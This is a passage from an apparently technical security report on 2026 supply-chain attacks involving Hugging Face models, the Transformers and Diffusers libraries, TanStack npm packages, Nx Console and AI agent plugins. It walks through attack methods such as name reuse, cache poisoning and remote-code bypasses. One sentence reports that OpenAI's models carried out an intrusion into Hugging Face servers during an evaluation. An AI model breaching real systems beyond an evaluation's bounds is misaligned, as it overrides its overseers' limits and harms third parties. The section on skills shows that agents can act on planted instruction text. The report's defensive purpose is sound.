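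- **Google's Vertex AI:** the catalog still marked such models as verified. The researchers claimed one of the names, uploaded a model with a backdoor and gained access to the container in which Vertex AI ran it. The container had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.
- **Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry:** the same method worked, and gave the researchers the permissions of the Azure endpoint that ran the model.
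- **Kaggle, Google's data science site:** several models had the same weakness, but the study describes no takeover there.

They also found thousands of vulnerable open-source repositories, some of which used an abandoned model name as a default setting. They removed their backdoors after the demonstrations and report no real attacks of this kind.

Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalog daily for models with missing owners and blocked users from deploying them. This should help, but the scan will miss a model if an attacker registers the abandoned name first, because the model then has an owner again. It would be safer for a catalog to store the hash of the commit it verified. Hugging Face could also retire the names of deleted accounts, much as GitHub prevents reuse of an immutable release's tag name. Saraf and Balassiano mention no fix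 by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and they wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. Abandoned GitHub names cause a similar problem for the skills that AI agents load.

The researchers advise users to pin revisions, search their code for names that others could claim, and keep copies of important models in storage they control. A private copy protects against later changes only if the model was genuine when the user copied it.

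### The copied page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

An attacker can also reuse a familiar model name under a new account name. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its official address was `openai/privacy-filter`. On 7 May, HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`.

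HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says that the attackers copied OpenAI's model card (the page that describes a model) almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

The script imitated a normal model loader and printed fake training results. A function whose name suggested a checksum test then fetched a command from a public website and ran it. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message.

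Because the command came from an outside site, the attackers could change the malware without changing the repository. Pinning the repository's commit would have prevented changes to the script but not to what it installed.

The repository reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. It sorted the accounts behind the likes by their names:

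| Pattern of the account name | Accounts |
| --- | --- |
| First name, last name and three digits | 504 |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 |
| Other | 10 |

More than 98% of the likes therefore came from accounts with names that a program could easily have generated. Some of these accounts also followed `anthfu`, which had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same malicious loader on 24 April. The names alone don't prove that the accounts are fake, but together with the shared followers they are strong evidence.

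The download count is a poor measure of the number of victims. The 244,000 downloads in 18 hours average nearly four a second, and a single program can request the same files thousands of times. Even a real person who downloaded the repository wasn't infected unless they ran one of its scripts on Windows. Nobody knows how many people did so, and HiddenLayer doesn't give an estimate. Pluto Security, the company behind the Transformers research described next, nevertheless cites the download count as evidence of how well a clumsy deception can work. The trending position is better evidence of harm because it put the page in front of real users.

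Checking the commit history or a signature wouldn't have exposed this repository, because its owner had published everything in it. Users had to notice that the owner wasn't OpenAI.

### Code that runs after the user has refused it

Some models need their own Python code in addition to their weights. Hugging Face's libraries have a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that allows this code to run. It is off by default, and while it is off, a library should not run code from a model's repository. Many companies rely on this safeguard when they let employees try new models.

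In May 2026, Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* described a way around it in Transformers, catalogued as CVE-2026-4372. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on computers that also had `kernels`, an optional package for downloading faster code for graphics processors. It came from a combination of three mistakes:

1. Transformers copied every setting in a model's `config.json` file, including settings meant only for the library's internal use.
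2. Its developers had blocked an outside value for the public version of one setting, but overlooked the internal version.
3. If the internal setting named another repository, the library downloaded Python code from there and ran it, without consulting `trust_remote_code`.

The model's own repository could therefore contain safe weights and no program. The malicious code was stored elsewhere, and the only trace of it in the repository was a name in a settings file.

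Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, about six months after introducing it. Pluto Security counted roughly 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in that period, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`, which the attack also required. Pluto argues that this requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because powerful servers with valuable credentials are the most likely to have both packages. Its own figures suggest that the requirement both concentrated and reduced the risk. The figures include many downloads by automated systems and don't show that anyone attacked real users this way.

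Updating was slow. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads.

### Why pinning the model may not pin the code

Pinning a model fixes the contents of `config.json`, including any repository name in it, but not the contents of the repository that the name refers to. Suppose the settings of `fern-lab/tagger-model` name a code repository called `quick-parts/speedup`, and a user has pinned the model to `41d7`:

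| Day | Model commit | Newest commit in `quick-parts/speedup` | Code that runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | `41d7` | `90aa`, harmless | Harmless |
| Tuesday | `41d7` | `b3e5`, malicious | Malicious |

The hash of `41d7` covers the text `quick-parts/speedup`, which is the same on both days, but none of the code. Users who pinned an old version of `trivy-action` had the same problem with `setup-trivy`.

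In the Transformers flaw, the function that fetched the code had its own revision setting. This setting was empty by default, so the function fetched the newest commit. The name in `config.json` could include a revision, but the model's author decided whether to add one.

From version 5.3.0, code that the user has refused can no longer load this way. Users who allow remote code from a different repository still need to pin both the model's revision and the code's, because Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for the code.

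### A check in the wrong place

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had similar flaws. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces them to the way the library split its work between two functions. The first downloaded the model and checked for custom code. The second then decided separately which code to load, and it could find code that the check had missed.

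| Flaw | How the code got past the check | Does pinning the model's revision help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-44827 | The loader treated a file with an unusual name as custom code, but the check didn't | Only if the pinned commit lacks that file |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The repository changed between the check and the main download | Yes, because both steps then use the same commit |
| CVE-2026-44513, with code from another repository | The check searched the model's files, while the loader fetched code from elsewhere | No |
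| CVE-2026-44513, with a model already on the user's disk | The library skipped the download function, and the check with it | No |

The second flaw in the table was hard to exploit. In Zaban and Shani's tests, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds to make the change, and the attack worked only if the user didn't already have the files. But the owner of a popular model could have repeatedly swapped the files for a brief time until the timing worked for some downloads.

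The researchers reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026, and another user reported the variants grouped under CVE-2026-44513. Hugging Face released a corrected version, Diffusers 0.38.0, on 30 April. The company moved the check to the point where the library loads the code, which is a better design because every route to running custom code passes through that point.

Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers that affects users who have agreed to run remote code. The library sometimes reads the settings from one commit and the code from a newer one, so the code that runs may not be the code the user reviewed. The library prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

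A less serious flaw was still open in September. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a model's Python code on the user's computer before asking for permission. If the user said no, the library didn't run the code but left it in the cache, where a later load that the user did trust might use it. The center knew of no patch at the time and advised users to inspect or clear the cache.

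### What the hub's badges, scans and signatures verify

Hugging Face offers several protections, which answer different questions:

| Protection | What it verifies | What it doesn't verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Verified" organization badge | The organization is who it says it is | That its files are safe |
| Malware scan | The scanner found nothing it recognizes as dangerous | That the file is harmless, or that it won't download malware later |
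| Pickle import scan | Which outside functions a pickle file refers to | That the file uses them harmlessly |
| Safetensors format | Opening the weights won't run code | The repository's other files, or how the model behaves |
| Signed commit | Who signed the commit | That its contents are safe |

The explanation of the badge comes from a reply in *Organization Verification*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. The badge would be most useful against copied pages, because anyone can copy a model card but Hugging Face decides which organizations get a badge. The badge doesn't protect users if someone takes over a verified organization's account.

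Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the hub scans every file at each commit. A file without a result may still be waiting to be scanned, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning doesn't mean the file passed. The hub uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says ClamAV doesn't detect attacks in pickle files, but this seems out of date, since Cisco has announced that ClamAV now can.

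The separate pickle scan lists the functions a file refers to and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that it is "not 100% foolproof". False alarms are also a problem, because code inside a weights file isn't always malicious. The hub also uses a scanner that JFrog designed to reduce false alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

Hugging Face also works with VirusTotal, a large database of known malware. Carreira and Quintero write in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* that the collaboration covers more than 2.2 million public repositories. Such a database is good at recognizing malware that someone has already reported. It would have had less to match in `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which contained a loader but not the program that stole the passwords. HiddenLayer doesn't say how the hub's scanners classified the loader, but they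 didn't stop the repository from reaching the top of the trending list.

Safetensors removes the danger of opening a pickle file, but it doesn't stop attacks that work without unsafe weights. The fake Privacy Filter relied on a script, and the Transformers flaw relied on a settings file.

Signatures on the hub have the same limits as on GitHub, and users have found them harder to check. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how authors can prove that they made a commit. But in *Location of Public GPG Keys*, another forum thread, a user pointed out that the hub had no public page with people's keys, so Git on the user's computer couldn't confirm some signatures that the website showed as verified. Hugging Face replied that it had discussed such a page but had no date for it. Without the key, a user has to trust the website's verification. With the OpenSSF Model Signing format,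 anyone can verify signatures without relying on the hub.

That independence would matter most if someone broke into the hub itself. According to Zaban and Shani, intruders did so in July 2026, using a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's servers and then reaching several internal clusters. OpenAI later said that its models had carried out the attack during an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had changed any public models, datasets or packages. Users who had recorded a model's file hashes before July could check for themselves whether its files had changed.

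## Malicious releases with valid provenance, May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker used the project's release workflow to publish malicious versions of 42 TanStack npm packages. The attacker didn't need write access to TanStack's repository or a stolen npm token. The malicious versions had valid provenance attestations, which named the right repository, workflow and branch.

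### From a pull request to the release workflow

GitHub normally gives a workflow little access when a pull request from a fork triggers it. But workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` run with the official repository's own access, including its secrets, and don't wait for a maintainer to approve a newcomer. This is fine for jobs such as adding labels, which don't run the outsider's code. TanStack used the trigger for a workflow that ran the outsider's code, because it built each proposed version to measure its size.

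TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) reconstructs the attack, with times in UTC:

1. On 10 May the attacker forked `TanStack/router` and renamed the fork `configuration`, which made it harder to find in a search for forks.
2. At 10:49 on 11 May the attacker opened a pull request, and at 11:11 added a malicious commit to it. The size workflow ran the code.
3. The code hid malicious files among the packages that the workflow had downloaded. GitHub saved these packages in a cache, a store that later runs reuse to save time. The attacker had arranged for the saved copy to have the label that the release workflow would look for.
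4. At 11:31 the attacker replaced the contents of the pull request with TanStack's current code, so that it showed no changes, and closed it. The cache stayed as it was.
5. At 19:15 a maintainer merged someone else's harmless change, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache and ran the malicious files.
6. The malware read the workflow's identity token from the runner's memory and used it to upload packages straight to npm.

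TanStack had tried to contain the risk by running outsiders' code in a separate job with read-only permission. But that restriction doesn't apply to the cache, which GitHub controls with a separate internal token, and the job shared its cache with the main branch. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) had described this kind of attack two years earlier. The attacker also copied the script for searching the runner's memory from the `tj-actions/changed-files` attack, including the comment that credited its source.

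When TanStack wrote its postmortem on the day of the attack, it hadn't yet confirmed from the logs that the size workflow used GitHub's caching action. *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* (2026), an analysis by the security company SafeDep, supports the explanation: it traces the caching step to a setup component that the size and release workflows shared.

SafeDep, unlike TanStack, says the attacker published the packages with a stolen GitHub token, which later appeared in a commit message in the fork. TanStack's account is more convincing because npm recorded the uploads as trusted publishing, which requires a workflow's identity token.

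### Six minutes to publish, half an hour to detect

The attacker published 84 versions, two for each package, between 19:20 and 19:26. They came from two runs of the release workflow, because a maintainer merged a second change a minute after the first. TanStack's tests failed in both runs, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but the malware uploaded the attacker's versions anyway.

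TanStack says an outside researcher detected the attack within 20 minutes. According to its own timeline, the researcher reported it at about 19:50, which was 24 minutes after the last upload and half an hour after the first. The report initially listed 14 of the 42 packages. TanStack had no alert of its own, and it considers the quick detection partly luck, since malware that didn't break the tests might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

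Removing the packages was slower. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version if other packages depend on it, so TanStack could only mark most of the bad versions as deprecated and ask npm to delete the files. It emailed npm's security team at about 20:30. At 20:43, a contributor to another project, Nx, installed one of the packages, which had serious consequences a week later. TanStack began deprecating versions at about 21:00.

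### The spread to Mistral AI and Guardrails AI

The malware stole passwords and access tokens from any computer that installed an affected package. It also looked up which other npm packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), the security company Socket considers the attack part of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, active since 29 April, and suspects the group TeamPCP.

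Two of the affected companies make AI software. Mistral AI develops language models, and Guardrails AI makes a tool for checking what language models produce. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, lists their packages by index:

| Index | AI packages | Other packages named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| npm | `@mistralai/mistralai` | 42 from TanStack, 65 from the automation company UiPath, and one from the search software OpenSearch |
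| PyPI | `mistralai` 2.4.6 and `guardrails-ai` | None |

Trackers report different totals, partly because some figures are for packages and others for individual versions, and the numbers were still changing. NewMaxx gives at least 169 packages and 373 versions across npm and PyPI as of 12 May. ZeroHunt's *Signed Is Not Safe* (2026) cites two other figures: more than 160 packages on npm alone, from the security company Endor Labs, and 416 malicious "artifacts" across both indexes, from Socket.

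It isn't clear how the malware reached PyPI. The copying mechanism that TanStack describes works on npm, so it could explain Mistral AI's JavaScript package but not the two Python ones. The Hacker News (2026) lists Mistral AI, OpenAI and Grafana Labs among the companies affected by the TanStack attack. Windows Report's *GitHub Links Internal Repository Breach To TanStack Supply-Chain Attack* instead places the TanStack and Mistral AI npm packages together at the start of the campaign. The evidence of valid provenance is strongest for TanStack's own packages and doesn't show that the PyPI releases had it too.

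Grafana Labs concluded in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intrusion was limited to its GitHub environment and didn't reach customers' production systems. It hired the security firm Mandiant for an independent audit.

### A dependency that appeared to be TanStack's own

Each malicious package also declared a deceptive optional dependency called `@tanstack/setup`. No package of that name existed on npm, and the dependency's address combined `tanstack/router` with a full commit hash. GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) explains that the hash belonged to a fork commit, which GitHub served under TanStack's address because forks share storage with the original repository.

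The malware was in a file of about 2.3 MB inside the main package. When someone installed the package, npm fetched the fork commit and ran its setup script, which started the malware and then deliberately failed. npm allows optional dependencies to fail, so it reported no error and left none of the commit's files in the project's folder of installed packages.

The provenance attestation covered the main package, including the malicious file and the dependency's address, but not the code at that address. A user who compared the attestation with TanStack's real repository and workflow would have found that everything matched. Someone reading the list of dependencies would also have seen TanStack's name and a full commit hash, which security guides recommend.

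A reachability check on the dependency would have exposed the problem, since the commit was not on any of TanStack's branches or tags. But zizmor runs this check on workflow files, not on the dependencies listed in an npm package, so an installer would have had to run the check itself.

In February 2026, GitHub (2026) added an npm option that refuses all dependencies from Git addresses, and encouraged people to use it. The option was off by default to avoid breaking existing projects, so in May it protected only those who had turned it on. For most people, this option is a simpler and better defense than checking where each commit came from, because a project that never uses Git dependencies loses nothing by refusing them.

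### Did the attack defeat SLSA Level 3?

Several reports said the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. ZeroHunt, for example, took this to mean that trust in the software supply chain had failed more deeply than before. SLSA (2026) replied that the signatures were valid but the reports had misstated the build level. npm's provenance reaches only Build Level 2, which doesn't require the platform to isolate builds from one another.

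Nobody can tell the level from the signature alone, because the level describes the build platform. SLSA names three Level 3 requirements that the TanStack build did not meet, and the timeline bears on each:

| Level 3 requirement | What happened at TanStack |
| --- | --- |
| One build can't put false entries in a cache that another build uses | The size workflow saved malicious files at 11:29, and the release workflow restored them after 19:15 |
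| A build can't read the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance | The malware read the release workflow's identity token from memory |
| A build can't influence the environment of a later build | Files from the pull request ran during the release, almost eight hours after the attacker had closed it |

The cache and the later build are clear failures of isolation. The requirement about secrets is more debatable, because the malware took an identity token rather than a signing key. But in Sigstore, anyone with the token can get a certificate for a new key, so the token was as useful to the attacker as a signing key. TanStack had given the release workflow permission to request such tokens, as trusted publishing requires, so any code running in that workflow could request one.

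SLSA is therefore right that a Level 3 platform would have stopped this attack at the cache. But if the same malicious files had arrived in a compromised dependency or a moved action tag, the platform would still have signed a malicious package, even with each build perfectly isolated. SLSA acknowledges that provenance records what happened during a build and can't show that the code was what the producer intended.

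The critics' practical warning was sound, although they got the SLSA level wrong. SLSA itself says that the malicious releases would have passed a check for the expected builder, repository and workflow. Level 2 provenance stops an impostor who publishes a similar package from a different repository, because the impostor can't produce a record naming the real repository. It offers much less protection once an attacker's code runs inside the real workflow.

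Reaching Level 3 on GitHub currently means calling a shared workflow that someone else maintains. SLSA acknowledges that this moves trust from each project's developers to whoever controls the shared workflow. This is probably a good trade for most projects, since a few specialists can defend one workflow better than thousands of volunteers can defend their own, but a flaw in the shared workflow would affect every project that used it.

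### Testing the proposed remedies

SLSA suggests several further controls, and the details of the attack make it possible to judge them. This table compares how they would have worked against the real attack and two variations:

| Control | The attack as it happened | The same attack, if the tests had passed | Malicious code merged into `main` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the attestation with the expected repository and workflow | Missed | Missed | Missed |
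| Keep each build's cache separate | Prevented | Prevented | Missed |
| Require a source attestation for the released commit | Missed | Missed | Caught if the merge broke the project's review rules |
| Alert when a failed run publishes a package | Caught after publication | Missed | Missed if the run succeeds |
| Rebuild the package independently | Caught | Caught | Missed |

Source attestations, which record how a commit entered a repository, would have added little here because the attacker never changed TanStack's source code. The release workflow ran on genuine commits that a maintainer had merged, so their attestations would have been genuine too. Source attestations would have helped with the hidden dependency if npm had required an attestation showing that the fork commit belonged to `tanstack/router`.

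SLSA says that an alert on packages published by failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours, but the timeline supports a smaller benefit. The first failed run ended at 19:20:47, eight seconds after its packages appeared. An immediate alert would therefore have come about 29 minutes before the researcher's report and more than five minutes before the second batch, which a very fast response might have prevented. But the Nx contributor installed a malicious package 53 minutes after the report, so faster removal would have mattered at least as much as faster detection.

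The alert also works only if the attacker makes a mistake. It is still worth having, since it takes little effort and there is no good reason for a failed run to publish anything.

Independent rebuilding is the strongest of these checks against a poisoned build. A second party builds the same commit on its own machines, with its own downloads, and compares the result with the published package. In this case the rebuilt packages would have lacked the 2.3 MB file and the extra dependency. The comparison works only if two honest builds of the same source produce the same files, or if the checker can explain the differences. Rebuilding also takes time, so an installer would have to wait for the result. SLSA mentions that users could install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original, which avoids the comparison but requires them to trust the rebuilder.

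Few users could run all these checks on every dependency, so SLSA proposes that a trusted verifier run them and publish one signed summary for each package. The summary's reliability would depend on the verifier's rules, and a verifier that checked only build provenance would have approved the TanStack packages.

### Closing the route through pull requests

On the evening of the attack, TanStack changed the size workflow's trigger so that pull requests from forks no longer ran with the repository's access. It then changed the cache's label to keep the release workflow from finding the poisoned copy, and the next morning it turned off caching in the shared setup component.

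In June, GitHub closed the same route for other projects by preventing workflows that outsiders can trigger from writing to the main branch's cache (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). These workflows can still read the cache, so most projects keep the speed benefit. The change would have stopped the TanStack attack at step 3, and maintainers didn't have to do anything because GitHub enforces it on its own servers.

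Another June change, version 7 of `actions/checkout`, blocks downloads of code from a fork's pull request in workflows with the trigger that TanStack used. GitHub (2026) planned to add the same protection to older supported versions on 16 July, but only users of a rolling tag such as `v4` would receive it without editing their workflows. TanStack's size workflow used `v6.0.2`, so a maintainer would have had to update it, as with workflows that pin the action to a hash. Pinning blocks security fixes as well as malicious changes, so projects that pin need a regular way of updating.

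The new version of `actions/checkout` also does not stop a workflow from downloading a fork's code with ordinary Git commands, and it does not cover some other triggers that have similar risks. Maintainers can turn off the protection with a setting that GitHub gave an alarming name so that reviewers would notice it.

### Staged publishing and other changes to npm

Trusted publishing lets a workflow publish without a person present, which helped the attacker. TanStack complained in its postmortem that nobody reviewed each release. On 22 May, npm made an alternative called staged publishing generally available. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), a workflow uploads a package to a queue, and a maintainer must approve it with two-factor authentication before anyone can install it.

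npm has since made staging the default permission. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), published in September, every trusted publishing configuration can stage packages, but a maintainer has to opt in before one can publish directly. Maintainers also can't approve a package until npm has finished scanning it for malware. A package can have several configurations, and npm accepts an upload that matches any of them, so a single configuration that still allows direct publishing can undo the protection.

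Staging would probably have stopped the TanStack attack. The malware would have queued 84 versions after two failed runs, and a maintainer would have had to approve them. But a maintainer who had just merged two changes might have been expecting a release, and whether a maintainer notices a bad package in staging depends on what they check. An attacker who added malware to a single expected release would have a better chance of getting it approved.

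Other changes protect people when they install packages. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirms that npm version 12, released in July, no longer runs installation scripts or follows Git dependencies unless the user allows it. The restriction on scripts also covers the setup scripts of Git dependencies, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had announced. Either restriction would have kept the TanStack malware from starting during installation.

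Gooding (2026) explains in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that npm skips install scripts that haven't been allowed, prints a warning and continues. Some packages fail later because they needed the script. Users may respond by approving scripts without reading them, and npm's approval tool shows the command but not what the script does. Gooding also notes that the new defaults don't stop attackers from publishing through a project's legitimate workflow. Malware can still run when a program imports the package, as it did with `mistralai` on PyPI.

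npm is also restricting long-lived tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. These no longer work for sensitive account changes, such as adding a maintainer, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). From about January 2027 they should also lose the ability to publish directly. That wouldn't have affected the TanStack releases, which involved no npm token, but it should make it harder for malware to spread with tokens stolen from later victims.

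A waiting period is less demanding. A package manager can refuse a new version until it is, say, a day old, by which time someone may have found any malware. Robert (2026) reports that pnpm, an alternative to npm, has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, while npm has offered the feature since February but leaves it off. GitHub's Dependabot now waits three days before proposing ordinary updates but still proposes security fixes immediately. Even a one-hour delay would have blocked the malicious TanStack packages until after the first public report. A delay gives less protection against malware that stays inactive for a week, and it works only if researchers and scanners examine new versions during the wait.

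### The Nx Console extension

Nx is a build system for large software projects, and Nx Console is its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026), Nx's own account of the compromise, traces it to the contributor who installed a TanStack package on 11 May while working on an unrelated project.

That project had a seven-day waiting period, which should have blocked a package that was 77 minutes old. But the project pinned pnpm to version 10.14, which ignored the setting without a warning because the waiting period needs version 10.16. pnpm had blocked ordinary installation scripts by default since version 10, according to Gooding, yet the malicious Git dependency's setup script still ran. Blocking ordinary scripts is apparently not enough if a package manager treats scripts from Git dependencies differently.

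The malware stole the contributor's access token for GitHub's command-line program. The attacker used the token less than a minute after the installation and remained active in Nx's repositories, undetected, for days. On 18 May the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, 18.95.0, in the contributor's name. At the time, any core contributor could release the extension without a second person's approval. Nx had required approval for its main products but had overlooked the extension.

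The upload passed Microsoft's automated checks for the editor's extension marketplace, including a signature check and a basic malware scan. At 12:36 UTC, a routine email alerted a maintainer to the unexpected release, and the maintainer removed the extension 11 minutes later. Open VSX, a separate marketplace that also carried the extension, sends no such email, so the malicious version stayed there for about 36 minutes, until 13:09.

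Estimates of the number of victims are far apart:

| Source | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft's marketplace | 28 installations |
| Open VSX | 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses |
| Nx's own usage data | About 6,000 activations |

An activation means that the extension started in someone's editor, so one user can account for several. But 69 installations and downloads would need about 87 activations each to reach 6,000, which seems implausible for a version that was available so briefly. Hsu suggests that Microsoft's figure may exclude updates to existing copies. If so, it would omit most of the people at risk, because many editors update extensions automatically.

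### A second commit that belonged to no branch

The extension contained only a small amount of malicious code. Kurmi (2026), in *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised*, found that when a developer opened a project, this code fetched a much larger program from a commit under `nrwl/nx`, the official Nx repository. The commit was on no branch and had no parent, so it shared no history with the real project. It contained two files instead of the whole Nx source code.

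The trick resembles the hidden dependency in the TanStack packages, but the attackers' access was different:

| | TanStack packages | Nx Console |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address that users' computers requested | `tanstack/router` and a commit hash | `nrwl/nx` and a commit hash |
| Where the attacker uploaded the commit | A fork | The official repository, according to Kurmi |
| Write access to the official repository | Not needed | Gained with the stolen token |
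| What requested the commit | A dependency listed in the package | Code in the extension |

The commit under `nrwl/nx` also carried a former contributor's name. That person's recent genuine commits were signed, but this one was unsigned, like the fake commits behind the Trivy tags.

Kurmi says the attacker used the stolen token to upload the commit at 03:18 UTC on 18 May, but the last use of that token in Nx's logs was two days earlier. Kurmi's time may have come from the commit itself, where the author can enter any date, or the attacker may have had another means of access. Kurmi also says Open VSX was not affected, but Nx's account is more reliable on this point because it includes Open VSX's download figures.

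A reachability check would also have flagged the Nx commit, as long as no tag pointed to it. The check would have been harder to apply than in the TanStack case, because the commit's hash appeared only in the extension's code and not in any dependency list. npm's new block on Git dependencies would not be a reliable defense. The extension was already running malicious code on the user's computer when it requested the commit, and such code can change the settings it runs under.

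Build provenance could have helped more with Nx Console than with TanStack. Kurmi reports that the attacker built the extension locally and uploaded it with stolen publishing credentials. A marketplace that required an attestation from Nx's usual release workflow would have rejected that upload. Kurmi also found that the malware could request Sigstore certificates and create provenance records, so with a stolen workflow token it could have published further npm packages that passed a provenance check.

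Nx now requires a second person to approve each release of the extension, and it monitors its GitHub logs for suspicious activity. It has also pinned the actions in its workflows to commit hashes.

### The breach at GitHub

A GitHub employee was among those who installed the malicious extension. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) includes a 20 May statement that the company had detected the compromised device two days earlier and that the intruder had copied internal repositories. The attackers claimed to have about 3,800 of them, a figure GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its findings.

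The statement blamed a malicious third-party extension but did not name it. The Hacker News reported that GitHub had confirmed it was Nx Console, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) names version 18.95.0. GitHub had found no evidence that the intruder reached customers' repositories, though some of its internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations.

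On 26 May GitHub announced that it was replacing several keys as a precaution, including the one it uses to sign updates for GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that customers run on their own machines. It did not say that anyone had stolen the key, and it said that the files it was offering for download were all valid. Customers' servers trusted only the old key and would reject updates signed with the new one, so each administrator had to install the new public key using a script from GitHub. GitHub published the script's SHA-256 hash so that administrators could check the script before running it.

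## Skills and plugins for AI agents, 2026

A skill for an AI agent can do harm with plain text, because the agent treats the text as instructions and can act on them with the user's permissions. The malicious Nx Console extension, by contrast, needed code to steal anything. Most skills come from a repository on GitHub, as did the code that the extension fetched.

### What skills and plugins add to an agent

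Suppose `fern-lab` publishes a skill for sorting email. The skill is a folder containing a file named `SKILL.md`, which holds a short description and longer instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. According to *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, when the description seems useful for a task, the agent loads the full skill into its context window, the text that its language model works from. The agent may then follow the instructions to read files, run commands or send messages.

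Most skills contain no scripts. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 11.8% to 15.7% of the skills from three of its four sources. The fourth source was ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, where 44.1% of skills had them. A scanner that looks only for malicious code therefore has little to examine in most skills.

A plugin is a package that can combine skills with other components, most often connections to MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to use outside tools and data. An MCP server can be a program on the user's computer or a service on the internet. Plugins for Claude Code can also include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments.

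Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* warns that plugins can run any code on a user's machine with that user's privileges. Anthropic adds that it doesn't control what plugins contain and can't verify that they work as intended.

### From a catalog entry to an installed plugin

In Claude Code, a marketplace is usually a Git repository with a catalog file, and anyone can create one. Following Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, an installation goes like this:

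1. The user registers the marketplace `fern-lab/plugins`. Claude Code downloads the repository and reads its catalog.
2. Each catalog entry gives a plugin's name and source. The entry for `mail-plugin` names the repository `fern-lab/mail-plugin`.
3. When the user installs `mail-plugin`, Claude Code fetches the branch, tag or commit in the entry. If the entry has none of these, it fetches the newest commit on the default branch.
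4. Claude Code copies the files into a cache on the user's computer, and may also install JavaScript packages that the plugin depends on.
5. Once Claude Code has loaded the plugin, the agent can use its skills and servers.

An entry can also point to a folder in the marketplace's own repository, an npm package or a zip file. For a zip file, the catalog can include a SHA-256 hash, and Claude Code rejects a download that doesn't match. The source can also be a command that produces the plugin on the user's machine. Claude Code reruns the command in every session, so the plugin can change between sessions.

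If a catalog entry has both a tag and a full commit hash, Claude Code uses the hash. This protects users against a moved tag, although the Plugin4Shell flaw let repository owners get around such pins. Claude Code also fetches the commit directly by its hash, and GitHub will serve a fork's commit under the parent repository's name when it is requested this way. Catalog maintainers should therefore check that a hash is reachable in the official repository before listing it.

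A user can pin the marketplace itself only to a branch or tag, not to a commit. Anyone who can change the catalog can replace the hash for `mail-plugin`, and users will get the new commit when they next update. As of April 2026, Claude Code installed updates automatically for Anthropic's official marketplaces, but users had to turn this on for other marketplaces.

### One version number, two sets of files

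Plugins can also declare a version number. Claude Code uses it to decide whether a user needs an update, but the number doesn't identify the files. For example, suppose the catalog entry has no commit hash and `fern-lab` forgets to change the version number:

| Day | Event | Commit on the user's computer | Version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Ana installs the plugin | `5a10` | 1.0.0 |
| Tuesday | `fern-lab` pushes commit `6b22` | Ana still has `5a10` | 1.0.0 |
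| Wednesday | Ben installs the plugin | `6b22` | 1.0.0 |

Claude Code doesn't update Ana's copy to the new commit because the version number hasn't changed. If `6b22` turned out to be malicious, Ana and Ben couldn't tell from a warning about version 1.0.0 which of them had it. If the plugin's author leaves out the version number, Claude Code uses the commit hash, which avoids the ambiguity.

### Who owns a plugin's name

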